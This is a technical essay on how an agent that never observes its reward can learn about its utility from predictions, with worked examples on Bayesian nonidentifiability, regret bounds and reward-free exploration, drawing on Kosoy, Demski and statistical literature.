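# Learning about utility from predictions when reward is never observed

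## Agents that never observe their reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that scores each step of its behaviour. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees this number at every step. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the usual setup, which comes from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward.

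People care about many things that they do not directly observe. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy (2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice usually cannot see the result when it happens, and she may never see it. Because she receives no reward signal, she has to rely on her other observations. She can find the account of the world that best predicted them and use it to infer what her donations probably achieve.

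Suppose that each year Alice takes an *action*, giving either to the malaria charity or to her local hospital. She then receives an *observation*. The hospital always sends a plain receipt, while the charity sends a letter that sometimes includes photographs of a village. Her *history* is the record of her actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that fixes, for every possible history, her next action or the probability of each action.

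A *hypothesis* is a candidate account of the environment. It assigns a probability to each observation after each history and action, and it may also specify the reward. Suppose Alice is considering two hypotheses. In the first, the charity delivers its nets, and each letter contains photographs with probability 0.9. In the second, the nets sit in a warehouse, and each letter contains photographs with probability 0.3. Her *prior* is the probability she gives each hypothesis before any letter arrives, which we take to be 0.5. Her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior by the probability of her observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If photographs arrive, she gets 0.45 for delivery and 0.15 for the warehouse, so her posterior for delivery is 0.75. This calculation doesn't use the reward.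 Her estimate of the reward changes only because each hypothesis links a prediction about letters to a claim about nets.

A year's gift to the malaria charity earns a *reward* of 1 if the nets arrive and 0 if they do not, while a gift to the hospital earns 0.4 in either case. An agent in reinforcement learning maximises the expected discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. *Utility* is a broader term for whatever quantity the agent maximises in expectation. It may depend on facts the agent never perceives, and it need not be a sum of yearly amounts.

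Theorists often model hidden facts with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of sets of states, actions, and observations, and a transition rule that gives the probability of every next state and observation for each state and action. A reward function R assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state. In Alice's case, the state includes whether nets hang over the beds, but she observes only letters. In the classical definition, the agent perceives the reward. Kosoy drops that requirement, so the classical version becomes the special case in which the observation contains the reward.

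*Regret* measures how far an agent falls short of a benchmark, usually an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Bayesian regret averages the shortfall over the prior:

Bayesian regret = Σ ζ(ν) · [U\*(ν) − U(ν, π)]

Here ν is a hypothesis, ζ(ν) is its prior probability, U\*(ν) is the best expected utility any policy could reach if ν were true, and U(ν, π) is the expected utility of the agent's policy π if ν were true. If Alice gives to the malaria charity in the first year and the nets arrive, a fully informed Alice would have done the same, so the shortfall is 0. If the nets do not arrive, the informed Alice would have chosen the hospital, and the shortfall is 0.4. The average is 0.2. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if some policy brings average regret to zero in the long run, whichever hypothesis is true. Alice's two hypotheses are learnable because they make different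 predictions about the letters. She can keep testing the charity often enough to find out which hypothesis is right, but rarely enough that the tests reduce her average utility only slightly.

### Perceived, imperceptible and unobservable reward

An agent observes its reward if it is told the reward at every step or can compute it from its history. If Alice worked on the village ward and watched her patients recover, she would be close to this case.

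The real Alice's reward is *imperceptible*, but she could find out about it, for example by paying a surveyor to visit the village and count nets. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies a simple version of this, in which the agent chooses when to observe the reward and each observation has a cost. One of its examples is a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes and doctors need expensive tests to measure them. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) allows more complicated arrangements. It adds a second process to the environment, called the monitor, which has its own states and determines at each step whether the agent sees the reward or a blank. In one example, a household robot gets a bad mark for spilling water only if the owner is at home, although the spill is just as bad when the owner is out.

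An unobserved reward is different from a reward of zero, and an agent that confuses them can badly misjudge its options. Parisi and colleagues show this with an agent that moves between three places, A, B and C. Going from B to C and back gives rewards of +1 and −1, which sum to 0. Going between A and B gives +2 in one direction and −10 in the other, a total of −8. The agent can ask to see any reward without penalty. If it counts unobserved rewards as 0, it can ask to see the +2 but not the −10, and conclude that the round trip between A and B is worth 2.

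In the last case no experiment gives any information about the reward. Kosoy illustrates it by supposing that Alice cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster instead of people in Africa, where the world behaves in exactly the same way whether or not the monster exists and however it fares. Such a reward is *unobservable*. (Parisi and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any reward that the monitor hides at a given step.)

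The reward from Alice's actual donation is imperceptible but observable, since other people can measure whether villagers live or die. She may never commission a survey, and so never observe her reward, but it is still observable. But whether a reward is observable depends on what the agent can do and see. If no surveyor could reach the village, and the charity sent the same letters whether or not the nets arrived, Alice's reward would be unobservable to her, though not to a villager. Her posterior would stay at one half forever. She would keep giving to the charity, since its expected reward of 0.5 is higher than the hospital's 0.4, and her regret of 0.2 a year would never shrink.

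An agent may also be unable to observe the reward for just one of its actions. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent with three moves. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, and the agent can never see which. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem solvable if a single policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent cannot rule out, unsolvable if no policy is, and hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of them. The snake-or-treasure problem is unsolvable, because left is best if it leads to the treasure and up is best if it does not. It is not hopeless, because going right is a mistake in either case. If the treasure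 were replaced with a copper coin, up would be best whatever lay to the left, and the problem would be solvable even though one reward is never observed. Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, which makes a problem unsolvable if any reward is never observable. The looser definition is more useful for an agent like Alice, because it makes a problem unsolvable only if what she cannot observe could change what she ought to do.

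### Not knowing the facts and not knowing the function

So far Alice has known her utility function and been unsure only of the facts it depends on. She values nets reaching the village, but she doesn't know where the nets went. She could also be unsure of the utility function itself. For example, she might know every fact about both charities and still be unable to decide whether to count lives saved or years of healthy life.

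An agent can know its utility function and still observe nothing that bears on its utility. The smallest example in Kosoy's essay has two actions and three states: a good state worth 1, a bad state worth 0 and a starting state worth one half. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the good state and the second always leads to the bad state. Under the other hypothesis, the actions are swapped. The agent receives the same observation whatever happens, so although it knows what each state is worth, it can never tell which state it is in after the first step.

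In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues consider an agent of the second sort. It has to learn its reward function, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers the function from someone's behaviour. The agent pursues its current best guess while it is still learning.

We can express ignorance of the reward function as ignorance of a fact. We attach to every state s a hidden label θ that indicates which function is correct, and define a new reward R′(s, θ) = R_θ(s). The agent then knows R′ and lacks only the value of θ. This lets us handle both kinds of doubt with the same framework of hypotheses and priors, but it obscures a difference in what could serve as evidence. A surveyor can report whether the nets arrived, but the second Alice can't learn from a count of nets whether to value lives or healthy years unless she also assumes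 some link between θ and things she can observe. For instance, she might assume that the considered answers of a person she trusts tend to be right.

Whether an agent is uncertain about its reward function or about a fact can also depend on how we describe its situation. Kosoy imagines a robot that has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. The robot sees every ball, every bin and the position of its own arms, but does not know which metal is heavier. If we describe the task in terms of weight, the robot knows its reward function but lacks this fact. If we describe it in terms of colour, the robot does not know which arrangement of balls earns the reward, so it does not know the function. Under either description, it can resolve the uncertainty by weighing a ball. The example also separates hidden reward from hidden state, which the POMDP model tends to conflate, because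 the robot sees the whole state and still does not perceive its reward.

### The exchange of 2019

Kosoy's essay appeared on the AI Alignment Forum on 7 April 2019. On 13 September, Abram Demski's *Do Sufficiently Advanced Agents Use Logic?* (2019) continued a discussion from an online group, where the two had disagreed about whether a theory of ideal agents needs logic. Kosoy had said that it does not, because predictive accuracy is enough to judge a hypothesis and every hypothesis should ultimately reduce to claims about perception.

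Demski raised the same doubt about prediction, asking why an agent that ultimately wants reward should score its hypotheses on anything else. The agent could treat each hypothesis as a strategy and keep the ones that had earned the most reward on average, roughly as model-free reinforcement learning does. Demski answered that predicting well and acting well are very different tasks, but an agent gets far more feedback on prediction, and success at prediction somehow turns out to be a good guide to success at acting. On this view, logic might be a third task that helps in the same way.

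Demski noted in a parenthetical remark, which bears on Alice, that the whole comparison assumes the agent gets feedback about utility. Without that feedback, the agent can judge hypotheses only by their predictions and must draw whatever conclusions about utility it can. Demski called this "a dire situation for learning theory", but one in which it still makes sense to talk about rational agency.

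In the comments, Kosoy disagreed with both the framing and the parenthesis. On the framing, Kosoy preferred to ask what guarantees an algorithm satisfies before asking how it works internally. The guarantee is usually a regret bound, a proof that regret stays below some limit, which is stated only in terms of expected utility. Prediction is still involved, because Kosoy proves such bounds with posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true.

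On the parenthetical remark, Kosoy said that the situation was not dire, because the April essay had formalised exactly this case using "instrumental reward functions", which depend only on what a state implies about future observations. Kosoy qualified this by saying that the agent in that setting can get feedback about utility, but not all the time and not without giving something up. The only alternative seemed to Kosoy to be a utility function about something like the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and Kosoy was not sure that this was worth studying.

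The qualification matters more than its place in the reply suggests, because Demski had written about an agent with no feedback, and Kosoy answered with an agent that can pay for feedback. The answer works for Alice as long as she can hire a surveyor. For an agent whose reward is unobservable, Kosoy offers only a doubt that anyone need worry about such an agent.

Demski did not contest that doubt. He had in mind a case with no particular assumption about whether utility is observable, as in the classic theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which starts from an agent's preferences among actions. He claimed only that there is a notion of rationality to study in this case, not that it was very relevant to their discussion. He also withdrew part of the original remark, saying that "dire situation for reinforcement learning" would have been more accurate, because he did not want to limit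 in advance what learning theory could usefully discuss. The correction is a good one, since reinforcement learning needs some feedback about reward, whereas an agent without it can still learn to predict, and learning theory covers prediction too.

Kosoy was asking under what conditions an agent can provably do almost as well as one that knew the truth from the start, and part of the answer is an assumption that ties reward to possible observations. Demski was asking what one can say about a rational agent before making any such assumption. He thought they differed because Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and wanted algorithms that achieve it, while he was looking for a notion of regret that would capture some feature of intelligence he did not yet understand. Kosoy rejected this and claimed to be doing both.

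Returning to the Savage case, Kosoy also suggested measuring an AI system's regret against an agent that knows everything the system's user knows, instead of one that knows the true environment. The user might model the world as a POMDP whose rewards depend on states that nobody can observe. The system could then learn this model, including the unobservable reward function, by communicating with the user. Kosoy called such communication protocols "not difficult to imagine" but did not work one out. The suggestion depends largely on the change of benchmark. A system that met the new benchmark would know what its user believes and values, but would have no further evidence about whether the hidden states are as the user supposes.

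## What predictive success can settle about utility

Demski compared scoring a hypothesis by the average reward it earns as a strategy with scoring it by the probability it assigned to what the agent later observed.

To use the reward score, Alice would give to the malaria charity for ten years and to the hospital for ten, then compare the average rewards. She would not have to predict any letters, but she would need to know the reward for each year, and she has no figures to record for the charity's ten years.

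Alice can always work out the prediction score. Suppose the charity's first letter comes with photographs, the second without, and the third with them. The delivery hypothesis gave this sequence a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the warehouse hypothesis gave it 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063. Starting from even odds, Alice now gives delivery a probability of about 0.56. She can use the same three letters to score every hypothesis she can think of, whereas a year's reward would let her score only the strategy she followed that year. Demski similarly noted that an agent with a model of the world can learn a great deal just by watching.

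But a hypothesis's prediction score depends only on the probabilities it gives to observations. Suppose Alice adds a third hypothesis, in which the nets sit in the warehouse and the charity stages photographs for nine letters in ten. It will get the same score as the delivery hypothesis however many letters arrive, although her donation is worth 1 if the nets are delivered and 0 if they stay in the warehouse.

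### Odds that no observation can change

Two hypotheses are *prediction-equivalent* if they give the same probabilities for all observations under every course of action. For any two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and any data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

D is the full history of actions and observations. Its probability includes a factor for each action the agent chose, but those choices depend only on the agent's history, so these factors are the same under both hypotheses and cancel. If h₁ and h₂ are prediction-equivalent, the factors for the observations cancel too, so the first bracket equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. This holds for every policy, including one designed to tell the two hypotheses apart.

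The probabilities of the two hypotheses can still change, but only in proportion. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, give a small example with three hypotheses and two possible observations. The first hypothesis gives observation s₁ a probability of 1/2, and the other two both give it 1/3. If the priors are 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, the posteriors after s₁ are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The second and third hypotheses have both become less probable, but the second is still three times as probable as the third.

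San Martín and González conclude that it isn't worth calculating separate posteriors for the second and third candidates, and that the statistician should merge the two candidates. This is good advice for someone who only wants an account of the data. Alice can't follow it, because she would have to merge the hypotheses in which the nets arrive with those in which they don't.

### Separating predictions from utility

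We can write any hypothesis as a pair (θ, ψ), where θ fixes the probability of every observation under every course of action and ψ fixes whatever else the agent's utility depends on. (The label for the correct reward function, which we earlier called θ, is part of ψ here.) This split is always possible because we can group prediction-equivalent hypotheses, then use θ to identify the group and ψ to identify the hypothesis within it.

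Once θ is fixed, ψ makes no difference to the probability of the data, so p(D | θ, ψ) = p(D | θ). Bayes' rule for ψ, with θ held fixed, then gives

p(ψ | θ, D) = p(D | θ, ψ) · p(ψ | θ) / p(D | θ) = p(ψ | θ)

The agent doesn't know θ, so to find its overall belief about ψ it averages over the values θ might take:

p(ψ | D) = Σ p(ψ | θ) · p(θ | D), summed over θ

The data appear only in p(θ | D). The other factor, p(ψ | θ), is the part of the agent's prior that links predictions to utility, so it was set before the agent observed anything. Data can change the agent's beliefs about utility only by changing its beliefs about θ, and p(ψ | θ) determines how much the beliefs about utility change as a result.

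Suppose an agent is watching a machine with a lamp that either lights or stays dark each minute. The machine's mechanism, θ, is either M1, which lights the lamp with probability 0.8, or M2, which lights it with probability 0.2. The machine also has an effect, ψ, on a person in a sealed room. This effect may be good or bad, and the agent can never observe it. The agent suspects that M1 machines are usually good and M2 machines usually bad, and then it sees the lamp light three times in a row.

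| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of three lit lamps | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, good | 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.2048 | 0.788 |
| M1, bad | 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.0512 | 0.197 |
| M2, good | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.003 |
| M2, bad | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.0032 | 0.012 |

The probability of "good" has risen from 0.5 to about 0.79, although the agent has seen nothing of the room. Most of that rise came early: the probability was 0.68 after one lit lamp and 0.76 after two. It can't go much further. Given M1, the odds of good to bad were 4 to 1 in the prior and are still 4 to 1, so

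P(good | D) = 0.8 · P(M1 | D) + 0.2 · P(M2 | D)

P(good) can never exceed 0.8, however many times the lamp lights. If the agent had started with a probability of 0.25 on each of the four hypotheses, its prior would not have linked the mechanism to the person. Seeing the lamp light three times would have convinced it just as firmly that the machine was an M1, but P(good) would have stayed at 0.5.

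The ceiling can determine what the agent does. Suppose the agent can leave the machine running, worth +1 if the effect is good and −c if it is bad, or unplug it, worth 0. Even if the agent is certain of M1, leaving the machine on has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2c. This is negative when c is greater than 4, so the agent would unplug the machine whatever sequence of lamps it saw.

Learning about θ can also make the agent's belief about ψ less accurate. If the machine is really an M1 with a bad effect, the agent's probability for "good" moves from 0.5 towards 0.8. The squared error of its belief rises from 0.25 towards 0.64, and more data will not bring it back down. Neath and Samaniego (1997), in *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models*, found similarly that in a model with two parameters, the posterior estimate can be worse than the prior one even as the sample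 grows without limit. The lamp agent still expects watching to reduce its error. By its own prior, it has a 0.8 chance of ending with an error of 0.04 and a 0.2 chance of ending with 0.64, which averages 0.16, down from 0.25. The accuracy of that expectation depends on how well its prior links θ to ψ.

### Nonidentified models in statistics

Statisticians call a parameter *nonidentified* if different values of it give the same probabilities for all possible data. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that this "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", a sentence that San Martín and González quote as the start of a long dispute. Lindley was right that a Bayesian who begins with a proper prior, one whose probabilities sum to 1, always ends with a proper posterior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, replied that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for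 some quantities the prior and posterior are identical. In the lamp example, this is true of ψ if the prior is independent, whereas if the prior is correlated, beliefs about ψ change and only the conditional belief p(ψ | θ) stays fixed.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, derive the averaging formula in a general form. The formula combines the prior on θ, which they call *revisable* knowledge, with the prior on ψ given θ, which they call *unrevisable*. In ordinary statistics the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate, but the influence of an unrevisable prior never fades.

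Under *partial identification*, which lies between full identification and none, the data confine a quantity to a range but can't pick out a point within it. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, works through an HIV survey in which researchers took blood from 787 people. Of the results, 699 were negative, 52 were positive and 36 were missing. If none of the missing results were positive, the rate in the sample was 6.6%, and if all of them were, it was 11.2%. Let s be the share of missing results that were positive. Gustafson's prior for s is uniform between 0 and 1, and the posterior is the same whatever the data. Testing more people in the same way would fix the ends of the range more exactly but would not narrow it to a single rate.

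A researcher could get a single answer by assuming that results go missing at random, so that people with missing results have the same rate of infection as everyone else. Nobody can test this assumption with the survey itself. Yet when Gustafson gives it a prior probability of 0.5, its posterior probability is 0.789. This happens because the models with and without the assumption have different priors for the fraction of results that go missing. The model with it treats every fraction as equally likely, while the model without it treats very small fractions as improbable. Only 36 of the 787 results were missing, which is more probable under the first model. The survey gave evidence about how many results go missing, and the priors made this look like evidence about why. An agent could make the same mistake with utility by taking a good run of predictions as support for its view of what is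 good, when only its prior connected the two.

To guard against this, Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior on θ but allow every possible prior on ψ given θ. They update all of them and report the lowest and highest posterior probabilities. If the lowest probability of a claim is 60%, anyone who accepts the prior on θ should give the claim at least 60%, whatever their prior on ψ given θ. They apply this method to a standard economic model of monetary policy, in which economists often assume only the direction of certain effects. These assumptions constrain the answer only weakly, so the usual Bayesian estimates depend heavily on the prior on ψ given θ, which data can't revise.

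*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) also leaves out the unrevisable part, putting a prior only on the choice probabilities that data can reveal. It then derives a posterior for the whole range of parameter values compatible with those probabilities. Both methods are useful when θ restricts the quantity of interest, as the test results restrict the HIV rate. They don't help the lamp agent, because a good effect and a bad effect are each compatible with either mechanism. However many lamps there have been, the lowest probability of "good" is 0 and the highest is 1.

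*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a parameter is identified for a Bayesian exactly when the prior makes it, with probability one, a function of the parameters that govern the data. Observations can therefore settle ψ completely only if the prior already ties each value of θ to a single value of ψ. In one of the paper's examples, a statistician takes noisy measurements of the sum of two unknown numbers. The measurements can identify the sum but not the two numbers, unless the statistician was certain beforehand that they were equal and can halve the total. Similarly, the lamp agent would have to be certain beforehand that every M1 is good and every M2 is bad. It could then become as sure of ψ as of θ, but no observation could expose a mistake in that assumption, because the prior would have ruled out the other combinations.

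### Convergence theorems for prediction

There are strong guarantees for learning θ, or at least for learning to predict as well as someone who knows it. A Bayesian agent forecasts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, called the *Bayes mixture*:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over hypotheses ν

Here x is a sequence of observations and w(ν) is the prior probability of ν. If the true environment μ is one of the hypotheses, then ξ(x) is at least w(μ) · μ(x), because no term in the sum is negative. The agent therefore assigns every sequence at least a fixed fraction, w(μ), of its true probability.

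*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the bounds that follow from this inequality. The simplest case is an environment with no randomness, where only one sequence can occur. Let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities that the agent gives to each correct observation just before it arrives. Since 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), the total probability it puts on wrong observations is at most ln(1/p₁) + ln(1/p₂) + …, which is the logarithm of 1 divided by the product of all the p's. That product is the mixture's probability for the true sequence, which is at least w(μ). Therefore

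(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

The total over the agent's whole life is at most 0.69 if it gave the truth a prior of one half, and at most 13.8 if it gave the truth one chance in a million. When the environment is random, the expected sum of the squared Hellinger distances between the agent's forecasts and the true probabilities is also at most ln(1/w(μ)). With probability one, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

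Ray Solomonoff removed the need to choose a list of hypotheses. His predictor M is a mixture that gives some weight to every environment a computer program could generate. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives his bound for sequences of 0s and 1s. If a program of k bits computes the true probabilities, M's expected sum of squared errors is at most (k/2) ln 2 plus a constant. M is an ideal, since a program can only approximate its probabilities from below.

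In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about forecasts of the whole future, not just the next observation. If an agent gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, then with probability one its forecast for the entire remaining sequence converges to the true one. The largest gap between the agent's probability and the true probability of any future event, however distant, shrinks to zero. Two agents who both meet the condition therefore come to agree with each other, and economists and philosophers often cite the theorem to explain how evidence can overcome differences in starting opinion.

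These theorems all concern probabilities of observations, and the lamp example shows how little they imply about ψ. One agent has the correlated prior and another has the independent prior. Both initially give M1 a probability of 0.5, so they have the same Bayes mixture and make the same forecast every minute. They satisfy the same bounds, and their forecasts are merged from the start. If the mechanism is M1, the first agent's probability of "good" converges to 0.8 and the second's stays at 0.5, so neither agent becomes certain of the true value of ψ.

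Perhaps the agent could treat ψ as one more thing to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov study a similar problem, in which a predictor sees a sequence of inputs and labels but only its predictions of the labels matter. In their example, the inputs are film files and each label records whether the film is in colour. The files may be far too complicated to predict, which makes Solomonoff's bound nearly useless, but the rule for the labels is simple. They prove that the predictor's errors on the labels still shrink. The sum of the errors, each raised to any fixed power above 1, stays below a limit that grows only polynomially with the length of the program for the rule, provided the program runs within a fixed time bound. The plain sum of the errors can grow forever, though very slowly.

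The theorem would apply to Alice if a surveyor told her each year, after her guess, whether the nets had arrived. In the theorem, the predictor sees the correct label after every prediction and learns from past labels. An agent with a hidden utility has no such labels, so ψ is not part of the sequence.

These theorems are also limited in what they guarantee about θ, because they apply only to the observations the agent receives under the actions it actually takes. If Alice stopped giving to the malaria charity after two years, her forecasts of the hospital's receipts would be perfect, but she would learn nothing more about the charity's letters. To plan well, she needs good predictions for actions she hasn't been taking.

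### Planning for a utility function supplied later

A good predictive model is enough to choose between actions when the agent's utility is a known function of things the model predicts. The *Treatise* gives the example of a patient whose test indicates a 10% chance of cancer. Missing a cancer has a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient or testing them further has a loss of 0.01. Acting as if the patient has cancer therefore has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1. The doctor should act, even though the patient is probably healthy. The forecast doesn't depend on the losses, so a hospital that assigned different ones could still use it.

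The same holds for plans with many steps. Suppose a task lasts H steps, each state the agent passes through carries a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can see which state it is in. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the agent's model gives any set of next states a probability within d of the true one. A mistake about what follows step t can affect only the rewards still to come, which total at most H − t. Adding these up, the model misjudges the value of any policy by at most

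d · [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] = d · H(H − 1)/2

The policy that looks best in the model can therefore fall short of the best policy by at most twice this, d · H(H − 1). For a task of 10 steps and a model accurate to 0.001, the loss is at most 0.09 out of a possible 10. The bound does not depend on the reward function, so the same model can be used for any reward function, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

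The agent still has to collect the data for such a model, and without a reward to pursue, it has no obvious way to choose where to go. Chi Jin and colleagues named this problem *reward-free exploration* in 2020. The agent first explores without a reward, then receives reward functions to plan for. Their method takes each state in turn, sets an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find policies that get there. The agent then follows a random mixture of these policies and counts which states follow which actions. It can ignore any state that no policy reaches with appreciable probability, since such a state can add little to any policy's value.

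"Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning" (2020) gives a method that needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy for every reward function, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per attempt. The paper also proves that no method can use fewer than about H²S²A/ε² attempts. Pierre Ménard and colleagues reduced the upper figure to about H³S²A/ε² in 2021. These figures leave out logarithmic factors. When the agent knows the reward function in advance, the number of attempts need only grow with S, not S². The extra factor of S arises because a later reward function could depend on any transition, so the agent must learn the probabilities of S next states for each of the S × A combinations of state and action.

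This helps the version of Alice who can't decide whether to count lives or years of healthy life. If she can observe both, she can study what the charities achieve now, settle the ethical question later, and then plan with the model she already has. But the reward function has to be a function of states that the agent observed while it explored. If someone tells the lamp agent to maximise the welfare of the person in the sealed room, its model of the lamp has no entry for welfare. It can only fill in the average reward that p(ψ | θ) implies, and further exploration will never improve on the 0.8 and 0.2 it started with. (This is also why regret guarantees fail when reward is unobservable.)

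### Success at many goals requires a predictive model

Demski suspected that a strategy scored only on reward could contain a predictive model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such a strategy must contain one under certain conditions.

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent observes. The transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent takes a goal as an instruction and acts on it. A simple goal is to reach some state, either eventually or at the very next step. A composite goal is a sequence of up to n simple goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or was trained.

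From the agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues can estimate the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. One such goal is to repeat an action many times and make a certain result follow either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, with the agent's first move committing it to one of the two. A competent agent tends to choose the alternative that is more likely to succeed, so varying the number 30 and finding where the agent switches reveals roughly how often the result follows the action. If the true probability P is 0.8, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 51 parts, the error is at most about 0.08. With 201 parts, it is at most about 0.04. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it keeps to the same δ on long enough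 goals. Experiments recovered accurate models from agents that badly violated the assumption of competence.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from even perfect performance on next-step goals. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, and it would choose the same one whether the chances of success were 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.49. Rare events are another exception, since an agent can do well on most goals without knowing whether something happens one time in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

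So an agent that scores its strategies by reward must still learn to predict if it has to succeed at many different goals. But every goal in the theorem concerns states that the agent observes, and the model it must have learned is of those states. Two agents who both know that the lamp lights with probability 0.8 could make the same choices on every goal that involves only the lamp, yet disagree about how likely the machine's effect is to be good. If a bad effect is twice as bad as a good effect is good, an agent that gives "good" a probability of 0.8 will leave the machine running, and one that gives it 0.5 will unplug it.

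## Why regret guarantees fail for unobservable reward

A regret bound has to hold whichever hypothesis is true. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the usual set-up, in which the theorist fixes a class of environments and looks for one policy that succeeds in all of them. The theorist judges success by regret, which compares the policy's utility with what a fully informed agent would achieve. A fixed utility target wouldn't work, because an environment may be bad for every policy. If a flood cuts off the village for ten years, no donor can get nets to it, but regret can stay small because a fully informed donor would do no better.

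The most important property of a regret bound is how fast it grows. If regret over n steps is at most √n, the average shortfall per step is at most 1/√n, which goes to zero. If regret grows in proportion to n, the average shortfall per step stays the same however long the agent runs.

One familiar obstacle is a *trap*, an action whose bad consequences the agent can never undo. If one of two buttons destroys the agent and the agent doesn't know which, it can't safely find out by pressing one. Kosoy therefore assumes there are no traps when proving a regret bound, but that assumption is not enough when reward is unobservable.

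### Two hypotheses that no policy can tell apart

Kosoy's example has a good state worth 1, a bad state worth 0 and a starting state worth 1/2. The two actions are a₊ and a₋. Under hypothesis T₊, a₊ leads to the good state and a₋ leads to the bad one. Under hypothesis T₋, the outcomes are swapped.

Let p be the probability that the agent chooses a₊ at a given step. The agent may randomise and may remember everything it has done, but its observations never vary, so p is the same under both hypotheses. Its expected reward from that choice is p under T₊ and 1 − p under T₋. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true would get 1 in either case, so the two shortfalls, 1 − p and p, add up to 1. Over n choices they add up to n, so the regret must be at least n/2 under at least one hypothesis.

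Yet the agent can't make an irreversible mistake here, since from any state the right action takes it straight to the good one.

The result is the same with discounting. If we multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ, so that utility lies between 0 and 1, the informed agent gets (1 − γ)/2 from the starting state and γ from everything afterwards, a total of (1 + γ)/2. With a prior of one half on each hypothesis, every policy has an expected utility of 1/2, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. Every policy also has a Bayesian regret of γ/2, which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

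### Replacing the reward with its expected value

Perhaps the agent could avoid the problem by giving itself a reward that it can see. After any history h, it can work out the expected value of the hidden reward:

ER(h) = E[R(s) | h]

Kosoy calls this the *perceived effective reward*. It depends only on the agent's prior and history, so the agent can compute it at every step. The problem then looks like ordinary reinforcement learning.

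Replacing the true reward with the effective reward doesn't change expected utility. Suppose Alice gives to the malaria charity in the first year, with her original two hypotheses. If photographs arrive, her probability that the nets were delivered rises to 0.75, so the effective reward is 0.75. If the letter is plain, both are 0.125. She expects photographs with probability 0.6, so the average effective reward is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which is also the expected true reward. The same holds for every policy and every year, because averaging a conditional expectation over all histories gives the original expectation.

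Bayesian regret does change, because the benchmark changes. The informed agent now knows how the true environment behaves, but it still has to score itself as if it didn't know. Suppose the nets are in the warehouse, so a gift to the charity achieves nothing. The informed Alice knows this and knows that photographs will come with probability 0.3, but she still has to score a photograph as 0.75 and no photograph as 0.125. Her expected score for a gift is therefore 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.3125.

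If the nets are delivered, the same calculation gives 0.6875. The hospital is worth 0.4 in either case, so the informed Alice gets 0.6875 when the nets are delivered and 0.4 when they are in the warehouse, an average of about 0.54. The ordinary Alice still expects 0.5 from the charity, so her regret for the year is about 0.04, instead of the 0.2 we found with the true reward.

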